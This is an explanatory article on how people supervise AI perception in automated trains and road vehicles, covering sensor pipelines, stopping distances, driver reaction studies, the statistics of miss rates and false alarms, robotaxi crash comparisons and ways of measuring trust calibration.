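# Human supervision of AI perception in automated rail and road vehicles

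## What does a person supervise when AI watches the track or road?

Automated trains and cars find people and objects in their path with cameras, radar, laser scanners and machine-learned software. Perception is the part of the vehicle that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. One of its tasks is obstacle detection, which means finding people and objects in or near the vehicle's path. Drivers used to do this work by eye everywhere, and on main-line railways they still do almost everywhere. Driverless trains already run on metros and airport people movers, according to Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues in *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*. On heavy rail such trains are rarer, often still on trial, and mainly haul freight.

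When software watches the track, the driver's task changes from spotting a child on it to spotting a child the software has missed. Someone supervising from a control room may see the track only through the vehicle's own cameras. How much either person can help depends largely on where in the chain from sensor to brake an error occurs, and on how much distance is left by then.

### From the sensor to the brake

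*The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (Palmer, Sema and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps a tram goes through from detecting a pedestrian walking towards the track ahead to braking. The tram, a 26-metre Siemens Combino, gave demonstration rides to hundreds of passengers in 2018 on a 6-kilometre stretch of the Potsdam network, always with a safety driver present. Its detectors are now old, but newer systems still go through much the same steps.

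Supervision starts with the sensors. A camera records an image, and an infrared camera can help when light is poor. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Each has weaknesses, so vehicles carry several kinds. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) describes a Hamburg commuter train with three colour cameras, one infrared camera, six lidars and four radars. Radar copes well with darkness and bad weather, but it needs an object of some volume. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, reports that it can overlook rocks, baskets and even children. On the Potsdam tram, metal power poles and sleepers returned the strongest echoes, and Palmer and colleagues could not tell a pedestrian's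 echo from the rest. A driver who notices fog or a dirty windscreen can guess that the cameras are affected too, but nobody in the cab can notice that a pedestrian's radar echo has been lost among those from the poles.

Next, a detector has to pick the pedestrian out of the data. For camera images, this is usually a neural network that draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as "person" or "car". The tram used a commercial detector designed for use in cars. It almost always found cars and pedestrians, but sometimes lost objects close to the tram when the camera was mounted high on the windscreen. It also produced many false alarms, in which the system reports a person or object that is not there or mistakes one thing for another. A miss occurs when a person or object is present and the system does not report it.

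A false alarm produces a warning or a burst of braking, which the driver can compare with the empty track ahead. A miss produces no response, so a person can catch it only if they happen to be looking at the right piece of track and know that the system should have reacted by now.

One detection in one image is weak evidence, so the software follows objects over time and combines data from different sensors. The tram did this with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will be at the next measurement and then corrects the prediction with that measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The software matched new measurements to known objects by nearest distance, measured in units of expected error (the Mahalanobis distance). If the expected error is half a metre, a measurement one metre off is two units away.

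This scheme failed on fences. A long fence appeared as many small objects close together, and the filter matched one piece with its neighbour, which gave a stationary fence a speed. Because fences stand right beside the rails, a small error in position was then enough to predict a collision. A driver would see the tram react to nothing, perhaps at the same spot every day, and couldn't tell that the fault was in the tracking rather than the detector.

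The software must then work out whether the pedestrian is in the way. This is easier for a rail vehicle because its path is fixed. Software can place the vehicle and the detected object on a digital map and check whether the object lies on that path. The tram used satellite navigation and motion sensors to locate itself to within a few centimetres under open sky. During longer stretches without satellite reception, such as inside depot buildings, its estimate drifted more than expected. Palmer and colleagues suspected the cause was a built-in motion model that assumed the vehicle was a car. Because of an error at this step, the software may correctly detect a pedestrian on the track but map them beside it, or map a bystander onto the track. A supervisor could see the mistake on a display that showed the object's position on the map, but not on one that showed only a box around the pedestrian.

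The software produced a single number, the distance the tram was allowed to move. It calculated one limit from signals and another from obstacles, and vehicle control used the smaller value. For signals, the limit stayed at the stopping point until the cameras identified permission to proceed, so a failed detection caused an unnecessary stop. Palmer and colleagues report that the tram never passed a signal at which it should have stopped. Object detection has no such default, because the limit is not shortened if no sensor detects a pedestrian. As a second safeguard, the team used lidar to mark which areas were free and which were occupied, which does not require recognising the object.

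The last step is braking, which the tram's software and safety driver shared. The software could use only the service brake, which decelerates the tram at about 1.2 m/s². The emergency brake reaches up to 3 m/s² but is likely to injure standing passengers, so the team left it to the safety driver. From the network's limit of 50 km/h, the service brake needs about 80 metres to stop the tram and the emergency brake, at best, about 32. If a pedestrian stepped out between 32 and 80 metres ahead at that speed, the software could slow the tram, but only a safety driver who reacted quickly enough could stop it in time.

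### Why a train leaves less room for correction than a car

Those distances follow from a formula. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The total stopping distance also includes the distance the vehicle travels during the reaction time.

| Vehicle | Speed | Braking rate | Distance to stop | Time to stop |
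|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 km/h | 7 m/s² | about 55 m | 4 s |
| Tram, service brake | 50 km/h | 1.2 m/s² | about 80 m | 12 s |
| Train | 160 km/h | 0.8 m/s² | about 1,230 m | 56 s |

The train needs about 22 times the car's distance to stop. Its higher speed accounts for a factor of about two and a half, and its weaker brakes for a factor of nearly nine. A car driver may also be able to steer around the obstacle, which a train driver cannot do.

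*SynRailObs* (2025), a paper on synthetic training images for railways, cites a lidar method that detects obstacles up to 500 metres away. If the train in the table began to brake 500 metres before a fallen tree, it would hit the tree at about 123 km/h. If a driver spotted the tree at 300 metres, the train would hit it at about 139 km/h. At that braking rate, a train can stop within 500 metres only if it is travelling at about 100 km/h or less. So even with a detector as good as an attentive driver, a train would still hit much of what it hits with a driver watching. Seeing the obstacle earlier still helps, because the horn may clear a person off the track and a slower impact does less damage.

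The braking times in the table matter as much as the distances. Palmer and colleagues estimate that an object's path can be reliably predicted only a few seconds ahead. That is roughly enough for a car, which brakes in four seconds, but not for the tram, which takes twelve, or the train, which takes 56. A person at walking pace covers nearly 80 metres in 56 seconds, so when the train would have to start braking, the person it is going to hit may be nowhere near the track, and neither a driver nor a detector could know that a collision was coming.

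One second of human delay adds 28 metres to the car's stopping distance, increasing it by half. It adds 44 metres to the fast train's, an increase of less than 4 percent. An inattentive supervisor is therefore a larger part of the problem on the road, while on a fast line the range of vision is the greater limit. At depot speeds, the train's stopping distance is closer to the car's. From 25 km/h, the same train stops in about 30 metres, well within the range of its sensors.

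### Who must notice an obstacle?

Both industries sort automation into levels. Rail uses the Grade of Automation (GoA). *Safe.trAIn*, an account by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS of its rail project, describes grades from GoA0, driving on sight without automation, to GoA4, with no driving staff aboard. Road vehicles use a scale from SAE International, an engineering association, that runs from level 0 to level 5. The official descriptions cover many tasks, including doors and departure, but for obstacles it is enough to ask who has to notice them.

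| Who must notice the obstacle? | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| The person who is driving | GoA0, GoA1 | Levels 0 and 1 |
| A person who supervises while the system drives | GoA2 | Level 2 |
| The system, with a person aboard who can take over | GoA3 | Level 3 |
| The system, with no person needed aboard | GoA4 | Levels 4 and 5 |

The rows match only roughly. At level 1 the system already handles either steering or speed, while the driver does the rest. At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over when the car signals. A GoA3 attendant operates the doors and can take over driving, but may be several carriages from the front when something appears on the line.

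From level 3 upwards, what a person supervises also depends on the operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads or lines, speeds, weather and light. A level 4 car monitors the road only within that domain and must stop safely if it cannot continue. A level 5 car is not limited to particular conditions.

A train can have a high grade on the rail scale without good perception, or any at all. Many driverless metros run in tunnels or behind fences and platform doors, which keep out most obstacles. An open main line has level crossings, trespassers and fallen branches. This is one reason decades of driverless metro service provide little evidence of whether software can watch an ordinary railway.

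### The people who depend on the detector

A driver on board is best placed to supervise the AI, because the driver can see the track or road without relying on the sensors. If sunlight blinds a camera, the driver may still see a pedestrian and can reach the brake. On the Potsdam tram, the safety driver also had a tablet that showed the system's current state. The drawback is that the driver has to keep looking while nothing happens.

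A remote operator usually lacks that independence. The operator works from the pictures and messages that the vehicle sends, so a camera fault can mislead both the software and the human. In remote assistance, the operator gives the vehicle information or permission, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the operator steers or brakes from afar. *Vernetzte Mobilität* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025), an answer from Berlin's transport department, describes a project in the north-west of the city, due to run until 2027, in which a control centre is to watch over a fleet of on-demand driverless level 4 vehicles. The German term for this function is *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervision).

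Passengers can do the least. They seldom see the track ahead, and even when they do, they can at most request a stop by handle or intercom. They mostly have to judge the operator and the people in the control room. Borsci and colleagues cite French interviews in which participants feared that remote supervisors would be busy with several trains or would not understand a situation from a distance.

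The assessor judges the system before it enters service and does not monitor its encounters with individual pedestrians. In June 2026, nex24's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) reported a trial of this kind of assessment in Berlin, where EDGAR, a research car from the Technical University of Munich, drove a city route three times. Three teams from the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection bodies, rode along and rated its driving independently of one another. The drives tested the examination method and were not part of approving the car. Three good drives can show how a car handles junctions and traffic lights, but showing how rarely it misses a pedestrian takes far more data and a statistical argument.

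### Trust, reliance and the Berlin S-Bahn trial

All four kinds of people can trust a detector too much or too little. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will do its task in an uncertain situation, while reliance is what the person does, either letting the system act or stepping in. A driver may distrust a detector and still let it act because the timetable is tight, so researchers cannot measure trust simply by counting interventions. Over-reliance means letting the system act when it is wrong, as when a driver does not brake while the train approaches a person the detector has missed. Under-reliance means stepping in when the system is right.

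Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the conditions at hand. Accounting for those conditions is the hard part. Palmer and colleagues tested the tram's signal detector on difficult images and scored how completely it found the signal lights, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached 0.75 under cloud, 0.73 in rain and 0.48 in sunshine with reflections, although in operation, combining several cameras and frames made up for many of the errors. Most people would probably be more wary in rain than in sunshine, but this detector did worse in the sunny images. A supervisor cannot work out such a pattern from the cab window, so somebody has to measure it and tell them.

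In July 2024, Siemens Mobility's *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time* (2024) announced a one-year trial of the system in daily service on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. One train already carried prototype sensors, and up to ten were to receive them. The system combines short- and long-range lidars, an infrared camera and a new three-dimensional map from the infrastructure company DB InfraGo, accurate to the centimetre. The software continually compares the train's position on the map with the positions of detected objects to determine whether to warn the driver or brake the train. The partners wanted to learn how the sensors perform in rain, fog, snow and dirt, and to adjust the settings to avoid false alarms.

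During the trial, the system only recorded, and Siemens Mobility stated that neither drivers nor passengers would notice it working. This is a sensible way to test a detector because false alarms have no consequences and the recordings show what the software would have done. But since no driver saw a warning or learned to believe or ignore one, the trial can provide evidence about the detector but not about drivers' trust in it or reliance on it. As of October 2026, the partners do not appear to have published a detection rate, false-alarm count or comparison by weather. The chief executive of S-Bahn Berlin, one of the partners, said at the launch that the technology could already support drivers, but there are no public figures to support this opinion.

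Siemens Mobility's plans after the first trial were modest because of the stopping distances. It foresaw an emergency braking assistant to back up a human driver, and automated driving at low speed, such as shunting in depots. A second year-long trial began in August 2025 on a Zurich S-Bahn train, again to support the crew, with a camera, radar, thermal camera and satellite positioning, according to Railway PRO's *SBB and Siemens Mobility trial obstacle detection system* (2025). Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania* reports that a German research train has since driven itself from depot to departure station, but that driverless trains will not enter commercial service immediately. Copenhagen has committed to more, and Siemens Mobility is equipping the city's whole suburban network, the S-bane, for GoA4 under a €270 million contract. However, the network's operator,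 DSB, told Railway Gazette International (2026) that the obstacle-detection technology for the project was "not readily available on the market".

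## How reliable must obstacle detection be, and how can that be shown?

A railway that orders an obstacle detector has to specify how well it must perform, and the obvious standard of comparison is the driver. European rail rules allow an approval body to accept a new system by comparing it with one already in use. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a human driver can serve as that existing system. The comparison requires knowing how well drivers detect obstacles, and until recently there were few measurements. Operators seldom publish accident records, and those records leave out near misses.

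### How quickly train drivers notice an obstacle

Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues (2023) tested 25 professional train drivers in a simulator for *When Something Is in the Way*. Now and then a plain cube appeared on the track 800 metres ahead, and the driver had to react as soon as they saw it. The cubes had edges of 90 or 180 centimetres, roughly the heights of a child and an adult. They were either bright orange, like a railway safety vest, or a duller orange-brown. Online, 70 people who were not train drivers watched videos of the same approaches and pressed a button when they saw a cube.

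The researchers also varied the train's speed and protection system, which guards against passing a stop signal or driving too fast. Some runs used PZB, the usual German system, which acts at fixed points along the line. Others used ETCS, the European system, which shows the driver instructions on a screen in the cab. In a third condition, the drivers had neither system and drove on sight at no more than 40 km/h.

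Obstacle size affected reaction time the most. Drivers in the simulator took a median of 1.45 seconds to react to a large cube and 4.91 seconds to react to a small one. Contrast made less difference, with medians of 2.0 seconds for bright obstacles and 2.54 seconds for dull ones. The online group's times were similar, although they were not driving a train at the same time. They took 1.53 seconds for large obstacles and 4.33 seconds for small ones, and 2.53 seconds for bright obstacles and 2.66 seconds for dull ones. Among the professionals, who had between 1 and 39 years in the job, experience was almost unrelated to reaction time.

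Drivers also reacted sooner at higher speeds, but the improvement is less impressive in metres than in seconds. The table converts the simulator medians into metres and adds the distance a train needs to stop at a braking rate of 0.8 m/s².

| Speed | Median reaction time | Distance covered before reacting | Distance left to the cube | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 8.08 s | about 90 m | about 710 m | about 77 m |
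| 100 km/h | 2.29 s | about 64 m | about 736 m | about 480 m |
| 160 km/h | 1.77 s | about 79 m | about 721 m | about 1,230 m |

The drivers noticed the cube from roughly the same distance at all three speeds, so much of the apparent gain at high speed may simply be because a faster train gets close to the cube sooner. At 160 km/h, a driver who braked after 1.77 seconds would still hit a solid obstacle at about 103 km/h.

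The results for train protection are harder to interpret because the runs also differed in obstacle size and speed. Median reaction times were 1.29 seconds on sight, 1.91 seconds with ETCS and 4.49 seconds with PZB, although Wasle and colleagues had expected the ETCS screen to slow drivers down more than PZB. The on-sight runs contained only large cubes, and the PZB runs included the slow 40 km/h trials while the ETCS runs included the fast ones. *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) combined data from these 25 drivers with data from 18 others in a second simulator and used a regression to separate the factors. In that analysis, reactions on sight were 47 percent faster than with PZB, and the difference between PZB and ETCS shrank to 7 percent, which could be due to chance. The on-sight runs always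 came last, so practice may explain part of their advantage.

Average reaction times (geometric means) for the combinations Cogan and colleagues tested ranged from 1.14 seconds for a large bright cube at 160 km/h to 15.73 seconds for a small dull one at 40 km/h. Differences between drivers accounted for only about 22 percent of the variation not explained by the cubes and driving conditions. The rest came from the same driver reacting quickly to one cube and slowly to another. An average is therefore a poor benchmark, because the late reactions are the dangerous ones. *Train Driver Visual Performance*, which models the same kind of task, estimates the probability that a driver has not yet reacted after a given time, which is more useful for a benchmark.

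Drivers probably detect obstacles better in the simulator than they would in service. They knew that cubes would appear, and typically met eight in about half an hour, always on straight track with a clear view. A real shift can last seven hours, and a driver may go months without meeting an obstacle. The task also left out part of real driving, because drivers only had to report a cube and did not have to judge it. *Beyond object identification* assumes that drivers also interpret a scene to anticipate what will happen next, such as whether someone near the track is about to cross it.

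The biggest gap is the number of cubes that drivers failed to notice. Tagiew and Balaji, who published the reactions from both simulators (711 by their count) as an open dataset, note that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives this number. The dataset shows how fast drivers react when they do react, but a benchmark also needs to include how often they miss an obstacle.

Tagiew and Balaji also collected results from outside the simulator, which are much less favourable. In German field experiments, drivers noticed a person at a median of 240 metres by day, or 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the distance was under 60 metres with or without the jacket. An analysis of accident data from an unnamed European region suggests that drivers can avoid about 28 percent of collisions in good visibility (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent), but only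 about 12 percent across all conditions.

That last figure changes what a detector must do to be "as good as a driver". Suppose a detector saw as far as a driver but missed one in a hundred of the obstacles the driver would have noticed. It would avoid about 11.7 percent of collisions instead of 11.8 percent. On a fast line, extra range or better night vision would prevent far more collisions than eliminating those misses. At depot speeds, however, a train can stop for nearly everything it detects, so almost every miss could cause an avoidable collision.

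### From accuracy per image to risk per kilometre

Developers often report the share of test images that a detector gets right. The risk to passengers and people near the track, however, is the number of collisions per kilometre. This depends on how often an obstacle appears, how often the system fails to detect it in time, and how often the obstacle then stays in the way. Accuracy per image affects only the second of these factors, and a low error rate per image can mean either a high or a negligible error rate per kilometre.

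Even a low error rate can cause frequent false alarms. A train at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, and a camera that takes ten images a second produces 360 images in that time. If the detector is right about 99.9 percent of images of empty track, and any single image can set off an alarm, the train gets a false alarm about every three kilometres. Software can suppress many of these by waiting for several detections in a row. If the errors in successive images were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in a billion. But they are not independent, because the same object can cause an error in image after image. The fence that caused errors on the tram in Potsdam was in every image the tram took as it went past.

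For misses, the same assumption makes the detector look far too reliable. A person who is visible for five seconds appears in 50 images. If the detector had an independent 1 percent chance of missing the person in each image, it would practically never miss them in all 50. But the misses that matter have lasting causes, such as a low sun behind the person or a dark coat against a dark wall, so a detector that misses the person in the first image will probably still miss them in the fiftieth.

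Image tests can also mislead by combining results for near and distant obstacles. A pedestrian 20 metres away looks large and is easy to detect, but a train travelling at 100 km/h cannot stop in that distance. If a test set contains many pedestrians at 20 metres and few at 400 metres, a detector can score well without detecting people early enough for the train to stop.

### Why most alarms can be false

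Even a detector with an excellent detection rate can produce mostly false alarms, because real obstacles are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a train meets one real obstacle every 100,000 km, and that its detector reports 99 percent of real obstacles but also raises one false alarm every 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km, the detector would produce on average 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

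If a line has r obstacles per kilometre, and the detector reports a fraction d of them and raises f false alarms per kilometre, the share of alarms that are real is rd/(rd + f). Improving d from 99 to 100 percent hardly changes this share. Reducing false alarms to one every 10,000 km raises it to 9 percent, and reducing them to one every 100,000 km raises it to about half. How often obstacles occur on the line matters just as much. If the original detector ran on a line with a real obstacle every 1,000 km, half its alarms would be real without any change to the software.

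Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on what an alarm does. If it only makes a driver look up, a hundred needless glances for each real obstacle are acceptable, as long as the driver keeps responding to alarms. If it triggers the emergency brake, the train makes a hundred needless stops for each justified one, and some of them may injure standing passengers. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more real obstacles. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

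### How many encounters it takes to show a low miss rate

False alarms are fairly easy to count, because they occur in ordinary train service and each one leaves a record. Misses are much harder to measure, because obstacles are rare and somebody has to know that one was there.

Suppose a detector has encountered n obstacles and detected them all. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

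To support a claimed miss rate below 1 in 10,000, a detector therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 47,000. At one obstacle every 100,000 km, 30,000 encounters would take 3 billion km of ordinary running. A fleet of 100 trains that each covered 200,000 km a year would need 150 years. The software would presumably be replaced many times in that period, and it is unclear how much of the evidence from earlier versions would still apply.

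The same limit applies to the human benchmark. Even if the drivers in the simulators had missed nothing, 711 reactions would support only the claim that drivers miss fewer than about 1 in 240 obstacles, and the evidence is weaker than that because the reactions came from just 43 people. Nobody has shown that drivers miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, so a railway that required this of a detector would be setting a standard that it cannot show its own drivers meet.

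Waiting for obstacles to appear is impractical, so developers have to create encounters using dummies on test tracks, recorded drives and simulation. These methods can produce many encounters, but 30,000 encounters count as 30,000 separate tests only if they differ in ways that affect detection. Repeating a test with the same dummy, clothing and sunlight mostly shows that the detector can repeat its result. Testing on simulated images also assumes that the detector errs on them as it does on real ones.

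Another way to reduce the number of encounters needed is to use two detectors that work differently. About 300 encounters without a miss can support a miss rate below 1 in 100 for each detector. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 obstacles. But if the second detector also misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, perhaps because fog affects both, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000. The developer therefore has to show how often the two fail together. This again requires many encounters, though the developer can concentrate them in the conditions where a shared failure is most likely.

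### Sixty frames from a metro tunnel

According to a recent report in the magazine Profile, a Russian team called SakhalIIn has built an obstacle detector for driverless metro trains. It looks for laser returns that do not fit a mathematical model of a normal tunnel, including the walls, vault, rails and the space the train needs, whereas many detectors try to recognise objects by their shape. It uses machine learning only to settle doubtful cases. The developers say that on sections of a new metro line they reduced false emergency stops from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre, and that the system detected a real person on the track at 55.5 metres in 58 of 60 frames.

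The approach makes sense for a tunnel, which changes far less than an open line, and a nearly sixfold reduction is real progress if it can be repeated elsewhere. But 1.8 false stops per kilometre would mean 36 on each run of a 20-kilometre line, 1,800 times the false-alarm rate assumed in the example above. The figure does not describe a system ready for service. It may refer to the detector's raw output before further filtering, since a train that stopped this often could not carry passengers.

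The detection result supports a weaker claim than Profile's "practically 100 percent". The system missed the person in two of 60 frames, or 3.3 percent. If the frames were independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 0.4 to 11.5 percent, so the data would be compatible with missing one frame in nine. But the frames are closely related. They show a person at a single distance, and if the laser scanner delivers a new frame every tenth of a second, as the reported processing times suggest, 60 consecutive frames last six seconds. They may therefore amount to only one encounter for estimating how often the system would overlook a person. One success in one trial is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95 percent.

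The 60 frames show that the laser returns enough points from a person at 55.5 metres, and steadily enough, for the software to detect and track them, but not whether this holds for someone who is lying down, partly hidden by a column or standing beyond a curve. The distance is also short. A train that brakes at 1.2 m/s², like the Potsdam tram, can stop within 55.5 metres only if it is travelling at about 40 km/h or less, even when it starts braking immediately.

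### What robotaxi crash rates show

Unlike main-line railways, road fleets have a long record of operating among the public without a human driver. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has the longest published record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles (about 91 million km) without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. Waymo conducted the study and supplied the mileage, but the crash reports come from a public federal database.

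The human baseline consists of police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same areas, limited to the same types of vehicle and road. According to Waymo's safety page, the researchers adjusted this baseline in two ways. They raised the human rate for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32 percent of such crashes are never reported to police. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes.

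Comparisons between a fleet and human drivers also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make a fleet of average safety look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

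Kusano and colleagues found that the driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in all three categories they examined: crashes with any reported injury, with a deployed airbag, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and crashes with a deployed airbag were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98 percent). The driverless cars also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers.

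In newer figures, not all peer reviewed, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. This is 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. The pedestrian figures are the most relevant to obstacle detection. Waymo counts 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 93. That is a reduction of roughly 84 to 97 percent, allowing for the uncertainty in a count of 7 but treating the human figure as exact. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

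The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the account of each driverless crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. With only 64 crashes, chance variation alone means the true reduction could be between about 60 and 76 percent.

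Like Waymo, IIHS found a lower crash rate than for human drivers overall, but its results vary more between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. Waymo's page gives a 90 percent reduction for San Francisco, but that figure counts only crashes with injuries and covers a later, longer period. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, but they show how much the result depends on which crashes are counted.

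The check is also not fully independent. IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and Waymo's page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. IIHS criticises the American reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. It could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, because neither published its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

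The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. The comparison does not require the missing mileage data, so it can include every company that has to report its crashes. However, the method cannot show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

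The human baseline is also open to dispute. It includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, while some road rules demand the standard of a competent and careful driver. It also includes older cars with fewer safety features. However, Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with human-driven vehicles of recent model years and still found 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Late-night driving is riskier than daytime driving, but Waymo's comparison cannot adjust for this because the official mileage data are annual averages. The comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways.

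### Why crash rates do not isolate perception

There is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but this is much weaker evidence of how well the cars detect people and objects. A crash rate depends on the whole vehicle and the traffic around it. A car that keeps to the speed limit, leaves a long gap to the vehicle ahead and never has a drunk driver will crash less often even if it detects obstacles no better than a human does. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into human-driven ones. Smoother braking or more cautious speeds could explain this, but better detection of pedestrians could not.

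IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* describes an earlier analysis, in which IIHS researchers estimated that only about a third of human drivers' crashes resulted from mistakes that automated vehicles would avoid simply because they perceive more accurately and cannot become incapacitated. To prevent the rest, developers would have to program the vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. A fall in crashes of much more than a third, such as Waymo reports, is therefore probably due in good part to how the cars drive.

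Crash rates can also hide poor perception. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the miss never appears in the crash data if the pedestrian steps back onto the pavement, or if the car is going slowly enough for them to jump clear. A train has fewer ways of making up for a miss, so a detector with a good record in a robotaxi could do much worse on a railway. To measure perception itself, somebody would need to compare what the system reported at the time with an independent record of what was in front of the vehicle, including in the many encounters that ended harmlessly.

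## How do researchers measure whether trust matches reliability?

Such a record would show how reliable a detector is in given conditions. To tell whether a supervisor's trust matches that reliability, researchers also need to know what the supervisor believed about the detector in those conditions and how the supervisor acted. Many studies collect only part of this, often a single trust rating at the end.

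### Trust in clear weather and in fog

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review on which much later research builds, Lee and See describe appropriate trust by three properties. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability; when it is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system (functional specificity) and the situation at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

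Suppose an obstacle detector detects 99 percent of people on the track in clear daylight but only 60 percent in fog. A quarter of its encounters with people happen in fog, so it detects about 89 percent overall. Three drivers each estimate how many out of 100 people it would detect in each condition.

| | Clear daylight | Fog | Average over all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector reports | 99 | 60 | 89 |
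| Driver A's estimate | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Driver B's estimate | 96 | 88 | 94 |
| Driver C's estimate | 75 | 36 | 65 |

Driver A's average estimate is the most accurate, but this driver's estimate in fog is the worst, at 30 points too high. Driver B shows poor resolution, lowering the estimate by only 8 points in fog when performance falls by 39. Driver C's estimate falls by the full 39 points but is 24 points too low in both conditions, so this driver will probably step in when there is no need. A researcher who asked only for one overall estimate would rate driver A as the best calibrated.

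Functional specificity matters because fog can blind the cameras without affecting the train's positioning, speed control or brakes. A driver whose trust has low functional specificity might take over all the driving in fog. More dangerously, the driver might trust the detector because the train has been stopping accurately at platforms, which doesn't involve detecting people on the track.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in reliability over time. If the train runs into a bank of fog in a valley and leaves it two minutes later, the driver's trust in the detector should drop and recover within those two minutes. A driver who relies on the past month's experience will enter the fog trusting the detector as much as in clear weather. But drivers can adjust their trust correctly only if they know what affects the detector, which can be hard to guess, as the Potsdam tram's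 trouble with sunshine shows.

The comparison in the table works because the drivers' estimates and the detector's record are in the same unit. Most trust questionnaires don't allow such a comparison, because no detection rate corresponds to a rating like 4 out of 5 for "I trust the system". A researcher can check whether such ratings rise and fall with reliability, but not whether they are too high.

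Researchers also have to specify which reliability the driver is judging. As in the earlier example, a detector can report 99 percent of obstacles even though only 1 percent of its alarms are real. A driver would then be right to be 99 percent sure that the detector would report a person, but badly wrong to be as sure that an alarm means a person is there.

### What the usual measures capture and miss

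*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. The main candidates for someone supervising an obstacle detector are questionnaires, gaze, interventions, take-over times and willingness to continue.

Questionnaires are the most common method. They are quick and cover beliefs that a person may never act on. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, lists faulty recall and an imperfect match with actual reliance among their weaknesses. People usually fill them in afterwards, so a driver who has crossed three banks of fog gives one answer for the whole trip. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established scales on which people's answers to different items agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 and 0.95, where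 1 is the maximum). This agreement means only that the items on each scale measure much the same thing, and the paper cautions that both scales may miss changes from one moment to the next. Asking more often would help in a simulator, but *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* considers questionnaires too intrusive for real operation.

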